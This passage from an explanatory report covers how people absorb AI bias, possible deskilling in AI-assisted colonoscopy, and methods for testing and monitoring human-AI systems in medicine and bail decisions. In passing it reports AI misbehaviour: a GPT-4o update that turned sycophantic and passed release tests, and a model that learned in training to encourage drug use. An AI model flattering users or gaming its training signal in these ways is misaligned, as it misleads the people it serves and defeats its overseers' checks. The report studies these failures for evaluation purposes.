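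Three control groups helped show why. Some participants saw other people's answers instead of the AI's, and some saw answers that were falsely labeled. The last column gives the effect size d, the change in people's first answers divided by the typical spread.

| Source of the answers | Label participants saw | Switched after a disagreement | Increase in bias (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 0.84 |
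| AI | Human | 16.8% | 0.49 |
| Humans | AI | 31.8% | 0.29 |
| Humans | Human | 11.3% | 0.10 (not significant) |

The label had the larger influence on whether people switched. Both the label and the answers themselves affected how much bias they learned over time.

Working with an accurate AI also improved people's own judgments. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted their own estimates by about 2 points (d = 0.28), while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (d = 0.32). Both effects grew when people worked longer with a single algorithm. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally.

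A further experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 percent showed white men. People who saw some of these pictures became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. There was no such increase among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

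The experiments did not retrain the classifier on the more biased answers, so they show each half of the loop but not whether the bias would keep growing. The tasks were also brief and hard to judge. Without an AI, participants' initial bias towards "sad" shrank or disappeared after the first block, which suggests that people can correct a small bias if nothing reinforces it. Doctors who later receive a biopsy result have a stronger check on their judgments than these participants had, but recruiters never learn how rejected applicants would have done.

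### Losing a skill by not using it

Sánchez searched the medical literature and found only one study with direct evidence that AI erodes health care workers' skills. Yet 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses were worried about this in a 2026 US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026).

That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that detects possible growths during the examination, and then used it for only some examinations. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4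 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

One possible mechanism is that doctors search less when they expect the AI to alert them. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when the AI was on. If searching less became a habit, it could continue when the AI was off.

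The study's design leaves room for other explanations:

- **Workload.** The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors tired or short of time. Venet Osmani raises this objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, and adds that three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over 27 years.
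- **Different patients.** Nobody randomly assigned patients to the periods before and after, and Zhou notes that it is unclear whether chance alone decided who was examined without AI afterwards. The share of women fell from 62 to 55 percent, but this can't explain the result, because men have more adenomas.
- **Missing measurements.** The study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

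The number of advanced adenomas per examination also stayed the same, so it isn't clear that patients were harmed. In a published reply to their critics, Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating".

If the decline was real, measured augmentation also depends on when researchers take the baseline. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients when they used the AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. A trial run after the AI was introduced would compare this with their rate without it at that time, 22.4 percent, and find a gain of 2.9 points. Compared with their rate before the AI was introduced, 28.4 percent, it is a loss of 3.1 points. Either difference could be due to chance, but a hospital that wants to know whether AI helps should measure its doctors' detection rate before introducing it.

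People can do worse after losing AI assistance without having lost a skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that would supply answers on request, until the researchers removed it without warning. On the next three problems, these people did worse than those who had worked alone throughout, and were more likely to skip a problem. A single session is too short for people to forget fractions, but they had practised less and were less willing to make the effort. The Polish doctors' habits may have changed in a similar way.

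### Later studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial that tested for skill loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
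|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the AI. Their apparent gain afterwards disappeared once the researchers accounted for who had done the examinations, because doctors with low detection rates did very few in the last phase. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

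This result offers only limited reassurance. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose a skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which ran from November 2021 to June 2025, and their improvement could have hidden a loss.

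Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in other examinations, and that such an effect may fade after the AI is removed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, counts against this explanation. It followed a hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors also kept switching between working with and without AI. Their detection without AI didn't decline, and it improved among those who had been good at it before. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

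In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. This goes against the concern that trainees are most at risk because they may never acquire the skill, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. A review of five randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, still lists trainees' later performance without AI as the first question for future research.

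Doctors may also rely less on a tool that annoys them. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used such a system. None left detection entirely to it. Mid-career doctors learned to ignore its false alarms, and most late-career doctors stopped using it, though several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved. A better AI with few false alarms would not give doctors this reason to hold back, so studies of today's systems may underestimate the loss of skill from future ones.

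### Remedies and what they cost

**Keeping some cases free of AI** shows what happens without it. In the heart attack example, the hospital could withhold the warning from a random sample of high-risk patients, but it should not do this once it knows that the treatment works. Estimating their untreated risk to within 10 percentage points would take about 92 patients, and about 23 of them would have a heart attack that treatment would have prevented. If the hospital needs time to roll out the model anyway, it can get the same information with less harm by introducing the model one ward at a time and recording what happens on the wards still waiting.

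Cases judged without the AI are less useful for tracking judgement. Glickman and Sharot's participants had absorbed the AI's bias from earlier cases before they saw its answer to a new one, so hiding the answer on a few cases wouldn't have produced unbiased labels. To get unbiased labels, a clinic needs readers who haven't worked with the tool, or a standard that doesn't depend on a reader, such as a biopsy. Both cost more than using the labels from staff's daily work.

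**Recording what people saw and did** lets developers see that the 15 percent rate is for treated patients. The record should include the prediction, whether the doctor opened it, and what treatment the patient received. If recording this takes 20 seconds a case, 30,000 cases take about 167 hours of staff time. But if doctors treat every high-risk patient, even perfect records contain no untreated high-risk patients for comparison.

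Older data can fill part of that gap. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) combines records from before and after a model's introduction to estimate what would happen without the model. In the heart attack example, this would keep the prediction at 40 percent through every retraining, which is the number a doctor needs when deciding whether to treat. The correction becomes less reliable the more patients and treatments differ from those in the old records.

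**Random exploration** means varying some decisions by chance to learn from the results. A bank could approve a few applicants just below its cutoff to see whether they repay, which it can't observe if it rejects them (the problem of selective labels). If it approves 200 of them and loses an average of €300 on each, the information costs €60,000. It could also measure k by randomly treating similar borrowers as if their risk were 10 percent or 20 percent. If 15 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second default, k is 0.05 / 0.10, or +0.5. But some borrowers would pay a higher interest rate, and some of those would default, because of a random draw.

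**Unaided practice** is the usual proposal for preserving skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) recommends scheduled periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In the 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they did not. At those rates, switching the AI off would leave about 8 more patients in every 100 with an undetected adenoma. Simulation avoids these missed adenomas but takes doctors away from patients.

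It is also uncertain whether practising without AI preserves doctors' skills. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without it, far more than a hospital would schedule as practice, yet their detection rate in those colonoscopies fell. If the AI caused the decline, switching it off now and then is not enough. Doctors might also need feedback on what they missed, for example from an AI that checks the recording afterwards.

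Some skills may not be worth maintaining. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. A hospital considering regular practice to maintain a skill should therefore first work out what its staff would do if the AI were unavailable, and whether patients could safely wait until it was back.

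## Testing the whole system

A developer can test a model by giving it prepared questions and scoring the answers. In use, people decide what to tell the model, which of its answers to believe and what to do next, so the system can perform poorly even if the model scores well. To test the whole system, an organisation has to measure the decisions people make with the model. It should first state the decision and the consequences of each mistake, then choose what to compare, test with real users, release the system in stages and keep monitoring it.

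### Stating the decision and the loss

Designers can attach a loss to each kind of error when the task is a specific decision, such as whether to biopsy a mole at a first visit. A goal like "helping doctors with skin cancer" is too vague to test.

Suppose that among 1,000 patients, doctors working alone miss 10 melanomas and order 150 unnecessary biopsies. With an AI's advice, they miss 6 and order 240. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 20 unnecessary biopsies, the total harm, measured in unnecessary biopsies, rises from 350 to 360, and the clinic is better off without the AI. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 30, the total falls from 450 to 420, and the clinic is better off with it. A clinic that sets this weight after seeing the results can choose the one that supports the conclusion it prefers.

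Even a complete list of the model's errors would not show this loss, because it depends on how the doctor responds to them. A false alarm may take only a minute to dismiss, but if the doctor acts on it, the patient undergoes an unnecessary biopsy.

### Choosing what to compare

Michelle Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. The article suggests randomised experiments that compare the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. People in the human-alone group should work as they would without the AI, for example by searching the web or asking a colleague, because that is what the AI would replace.

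Adding a group to a trial can show which part of a system is useful. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which two medical centres in western China randomly assigned 2,138 patients and care partners to use a chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. If the trial had included only the last two groups, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the chatbot from that of the staff's attention.

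Designers must also decide whether to randomise cases or people. Randomising cases is efficient because each doctor sees some with advice and some without. But doctors may learn from the advice and apply it to the cases without it, as Glickman and Sharot's participants absorbed their AI's bias. The trial would then understate the effect of the advice. Randomising doctors avoids this problem. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial that did so, with 52 clusters of patients whose clinician had a language model and 51 clusters whose clinician did not. The researchers still had to exclude 254 visits because departures from the protocol might have put them in the wrong group.

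### Medical chatbots and the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Oxford, shows how much a test with real users can add. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about a health problem at home. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses across ten scenarios.

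Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant: mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

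The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that participants who used a model named a relevant medical condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for the control group. The models made people worse at naming conditions, although each model alone was right more than 90 percent of the time. Participants with a model chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

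In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition less often than when they were given the full scenario, partly because participants left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and participants added further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Participants also failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7 percent were correct, which is only slightly better.

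Some failures came from the models. For example, two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario.

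They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge in 300 conversations. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right action 57.3 percent of the time, both higher rates than those of the real users. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

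The simulation was also of little use for finding the difficult scenarios, which it could have helped developers do if it had merely overestimated every score by the same amount. For naming conditions, real users were no more likely to do well on the scenarios where simulated users did well than on the others. For choosing an action, when simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average, and that estimate was uncertain.

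The gap between the models and their users may be somewhat smaller than it looks. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant, which favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. They also read about symptoms instead of having them, and a person in pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. Neither point explains why people with a model did worse than people without one, since both groups answered the same questions about the same scenarios.

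### Whether newer models do better

Participants in that study used the models between August and October 2024. No one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models and members of the public, but some newer evidence is relevant to parts of the problem.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on vague opening messages in July 2026. One imaginary patient wrote only that they were throwing up and that it might be food poisoning. In later messages, the patient revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, which can be an emergency. Each of the three models was tested on four such cases, and in 9 of the 12 conversations the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models did this when given a short instruction to ask questions first, but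 only one of them then asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

OpenAI's consumer health service has a related weakness. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that, across 960 responses to written cases, the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. Hua and colleagues note that its advice in borderline cases also changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms. Both tests show that newer models can still mishandle a first message, but because neither had human participants, they don't show whether people now do better with a model than without one.

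Larger trials with people could answer that. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* registers a trial with 6,360 participants, completed in July 2025. According to a copy of the registration on the website Syfrah, participants answered a question unaided, then answered it again using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. This gives each person an unaided score, and the search-engine group shows how much people improve just from a second attempt with some help. Another trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is recruiting participants. It compares an ordinary chatbot with a structured one designed to help when people leave out symptoms or misread advice.

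People with some medical training can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model got 77.5 percent right, and those without got 32.4 percent. But in the pilot study *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, student teams with a model were neither faster nor more accurate in simulated emergencies, and they talked to each other less. A company therefore has to test its system with its intended users doing the task under realistic conditions.

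### When simulated people are good enough

Simulated people are an acceptable substitute for real ones when the question is about the model's behaviour and the answer doesn't depend on how a real person would react. Hua and colleagues established without real patients that the models gave advice before asking questions, but they would need real patients to find out whether people stop reading after the advice.

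Simulation also lets developers cover many kinds of user cheaply. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* used 60 invented people who differed in age, health literacy, trust in medicine and access to a doctor. If the model gives any of them dangerous advice, developers have found a fault worth fixing, but a clean result doesn't show that real users are safe, because they may leave out a symptom that every simulated user mentions. Simulated users are also the right choice for tests that could harm people, such as those in which Williams and colleagues' model learned to encourage drug use.

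Before developers use simulated users to estimate how well real people will do, they have to show that the simulation predicts real users' results. They could test five versions of a chatbot with both simulated and real users. If the versions rank in roughly the same order for both groups, developers can screen later versions with simulated users and test the best one with real users before release. They would need to repeat this check after a major change to the model or its users.

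### Randomising whether a judge sees the advice

Written scenarios have known answers, but many real decisions have selective labels, meaning that the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A court that requires cash bail never learns whether the person would have returned to court without it. The law may also require a judge to make every decision, so researchers can't let an AI decide alone for comparison.

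*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a court can learn by randomising whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. In an invented example, 1,000 people have hearings where the judge sees no recommendation, and another 1,000 have hearings where the judge sees one.

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
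| Released, then missed court | 150 | 130 |
| Released, then attended | 600 | 570 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 300 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would attend court if released. N is unknown, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. The judges gave unnecessary bail to N − 600 people without the recommendation and N − 570 with it, which is 30 more whatever N is. The recommendation also prevented 20 missed court dates. If both mistakes are equally bad, the recommendation led to a net increase of 10 mistakes per 1,000 people. If an unnecessary bail is half as bad as a missed court date, the 30 extra ones count as 15 missed court dates, so the recommendation reduced the loss by 5.

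In general, if ℓ is the cost of an unnecessary bail compared with a missed court date,

change in loss = change in share released who miss court − ℓ × change in share released who attend

The method assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if a judge told people they were "high risk", since that might change their behaviour directly. The method also assumes that a recommendation in one case doesn't influence the judge's later decisions. The researchers analysed only first arrests to make this more plausible.

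The AI didn't decide alone in any group, but its recommendations exist for every case, so the researchers could calculate a range for how it would have done. Suppose the judge released 200 people for whom the AI recommended bail, and 50 of them missed court. Following the AI would have corrected 50 mistakes and made 150 new ones, for a net increase of 100. The judge also set bail for 80 people whom the AI would have released, and nobody knows how many of them would have attended court if released. The best case for the AI is that all 80 would have, and the worst is that none would. The AI alone would have made between 20 and 180 more mistakes than the judge, so it does worse even in its best case. Ben-Michael and colleagues can often narrow such a range with outcomes from the other group, where judges may have released similar people.

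They applied the method to 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or for release without payment.

The recommendation did not significantly improve the judges' decisions, and their rate of mistakes stayed the same. Following the recommendation every time would have been significantly worse than leaving the decision to judges, for both missed court dates and new violent crime. This is mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail. A language model deciding in the judge's place would also have done worse, though the paper is from 2024 and a current model might not.

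Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found nearly the opposite about a different algorithm, which outperformed 90 percent of the judges who overrode it. A court therefore can't assume that either result applies to its own judges and tool. The Dane County result also comes from interim data, and with about 950 cases per group, the study could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points. The study also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have missed court if released without paying, even if they would have missed it after paying too.

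### Measuring influence and reliance

The Dane County judges agreed with the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when they saw it. Judges who had not seen it made the decision it would have recommended 69.9 percent of the time, so its measured influence on agreement was only 5.6 percentage points.

The published counts also show that the tool influenced judges in both directions. When it recommended bail, judges who saw the recommendation imposed bail in 52 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for judges who didn't. When it recommended release, the rates were 11 and 15 percent, respectively. The two shifts almost cancelled out, so the overall bail rate was 25 or 26 percent whether or not judges saw the recommendation. An official who watched only that rate would have concluded that the judges ignored the tool.

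To find out whether people follow advice in the *right* cases, researchers need to know who was correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, Ben and the AI disagreed at first in 250. The AI was right in 150 of these, and Ben switched to its answer in 70 of those 150. Ben was right in the other 100, and he switched away from his own answer in 30 of them.

| Measure | Formula | Ben |
|---|---|---|
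| Agreement rate | final answers that match the AI / all cases | 850 / 1,000 = 85% |
| Switching rate | switches to the AI's answer / disagreements | 100 / 250 = 40% |
| Overreliance | switches to a wrong AI answer / disagreements where the AI was wrong | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| Underreliance | refusals of a right AI answer / disagreements where the AI was right | 80 / 150 = 53% |

Suppose Carla starts with the same answers and also switches 100 times, but 70 of her switches are to wrong answers and 30 are to right ones. Her agreement rate is also 85 percent, but she gets 760 cases right, while Ben gets 840. Both of them agreed with the AI on 750 cases from the start, so even someone who never looked at the AI's answers would have an agreement rate of 75 percent.

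For numerical judgements, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A doctor who moves from 20 to 30 percent after seeing the AI's estimate of 60 percent has given the advice a weight of 10/40, or 0.25. Like the switching rate, this weight measures the advice's influence, but not whether the doctor should have moved further.

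*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two reasons why people do worse than they could when they use an AI's advice. They may misplace their trust, following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may use information poorly and follow it in the wrong cases.

Suppose Ben's 250 disagreements with the AI are over 150 sharp photographs, where the AI is right in 120, and 100 blurred ones, where Ben is right in 70. If sharpness is the only clue to who is right, Ben's best strategy is to follow the AI on every sharp photograph and keep his own answer on every blurred one. That gives 120 + 70 = 190 right answers. Ben got 140, which is 50 fewer.

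Ben followed the AI only 100 times, though the best strategy follows it 150 times. With 100 switches, he would have done best to use them all on sharp photographs. He would then have got 80 of those right, 10 of the other 50 sharp ones, and 70 of the blurred ones, for a total of 160. He therefore lost 190 − 160 = 30 right answers by trusting the AI too little, and the other 20 by switching in the wrong cases. Telling him how good the AI is could recover some of the 30. To recover the 20, the clinic would have to teach him to pay attention to sharpness, or mark the blurred photographs on his screen.

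### How many cases a test needs

Small improvements take surprisingly large trials to detect. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real one (the test's power). For two accuracy rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent cases in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

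Distinguishing 80 percent from 82 percent requires about 6,030 cases per group, calculated as 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1476) / 0.0004. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple that number.

By the same formula, the 600 responses per group in the Oxford study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more in choosing the right action. The study shows that the chatbots didn't help a lot with that choice, but they could have helped or harmed a little. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment with AI-generated medical information, planned for 45 people per group, assuming that the effect would double the odds of a given response. Doubling the odds would raise an accuracy of 80 percent to 89 percent. The experiment also had to exclude 83 of the 275 people recruited. Most of these exclusions were of a kind that an organisation should plan for in an online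 test.

Judging the same cases with and without the AI can reduce the number. Only cases where the two results differ then provide evidence about which is better. Suppose the AI's help turns a wrong answer into a right one in 6 percent of cases and does the reverse in 4 percent, for the same gain of 2 points. The test needs about

7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960 cases

each judged twice, instead of 12,060 separate ones. If the two answers to a case were unrelated, about 31 percent of cases would differ and the test would need about 6,000 cases again. Different doctors can judge each case in the two conditions, or the same doctor can return to it months later, after forgetting it. This works for stored photographs with known diagnoses but not for bail hearings, which happen once.

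The formulas also assume that cases are independent, but cases often aren't. The primary care trial analysed 9,347 visits, or about 91 per cluster. If results within a cluster are even slightly correlated, at 0.02, the effective number of visits shrinks by a factor of 1 + 90 × 0.02 = 2.8, to about 3,340. AI advice can make this worse by giving many people the same wrong answer. In 3 of the 18 scenarios in the trauma study, every team with a language model answered incorrectly. Adding teams to those scenarios would have revealed little, so it is often better to spend a test budget on new cases than on new participants.

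### Releasing in stages

A trial uses selected cases, and its participants know they are being watched. Organisations can release the system in stages to learn what changes in ordinary use without exposing everyone to it at once.

An organisation can start by running the AI on live cases without showing its output to anyone. This reveals missing data, unexpected kinds of case and changes in how often the AI is confident. It also provides a baseline for staff working without the AI. Next, a small random group of staff can use the system while the rest continue as before. This shows whether people use it as intended and whether their decisions improve. If they do, the organisation can widen access gradually and keep a comparison group for as long as that is ethical.

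Before each stage, the organisation needs to set a limit at which it will stop and return to the old version. The number of uses in a stage determines which harms it can rule out. If an event never occurs in n independent uses, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 percent confidence). After 300 uses without a serious injury, the rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, so a release to 100,000 people could seriously injure about 1,000 of them.

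Measures chosen in advance also miss problems nobody thought of, as OpenAI found when its GPT-4o update passed release tests that didn't measure sycophancy. Someone should therefore read a random sample of real sessions at every stage and have the authority to delay the next stage.

### Monitoring the system in use

The easiest data to record are often the least informative. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses logs from 116,890 sessions with Symptomate, a public symptom checker. The logs contain users' symptoms, the number of questions, the recommended level of care and what users said they would do next. To learn whether the advice was right, the company would also have to find out what was wrong with the users.

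Override and edit rates have a similar limitation. A hospital may find that doctors change 40 percent of an AI's draft letters, but most of the edits could be to greetings and only a few to doses. The hospital should count minor and serious edits separately, and check a sample of the serious ones to see whether the AI's draft or the doctor's edit was right.

Reviewing overrides cannot find the errors that people and the AI share, so the organisation must also audit cases where staff accepted the AI's answer. Suppose staff accept the AI's answer in 9,500 of 10,000 cases a month. An expert reviews 300 of the 9,500, chosen at random, and finds 9 wrong. The estimate is then about 285 accepted errors a month, with a plausible range of roughly 150 to 530. The expert should judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, because seeing it first may lead the expert to accept the same errors.

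Real errors may be too rare to show whether people are still checking, so an organization can plant test cases that contain known errors, like the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers mostly approved. If staff catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67 and 89 percent. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, because staff may catch an absurd diagnosis and miss a plausible one. They should be rare, because people look harder when they expect many errors. The system must stop a planted error before it reaches a patient or customer. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when.

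The table lists what common failures tend to leave in the records and how to check for each.

| Failure | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People approve without reading | Decisions get faster and overrides fall | Catch rate on planted errors |
| People reject good advice | Overrides stay high after the AI improves | Share of overrides that replaced a right answer |
| The wrong cases go to the AI | The share of cases sent to humans shifts | Expert review of cases no human saw |
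| Training rewards the wrong behaviour | Ratings rise while more sessions end without a result | Task success in a random sample of all sessions |
| Predictions change the outcomes | Predicted risks look too high where staff acted on warnings | Outcomes grouped by treatment |
| People lose a skill | Results fall when the AI is off | Comparison with scores from before launch |

A single warning sign can have a harmless cause. Suppose staff override 4 percent of the AI's answers after an update, down from 8 percent. If they still catch 80 percent of planted errors and audits find fewer mistakes among the answers they accept, the AI has probably improved. If they now catch only 40 percent, they have started to approve answers without checking them, and the organisation should fix that before relying on their approval again.
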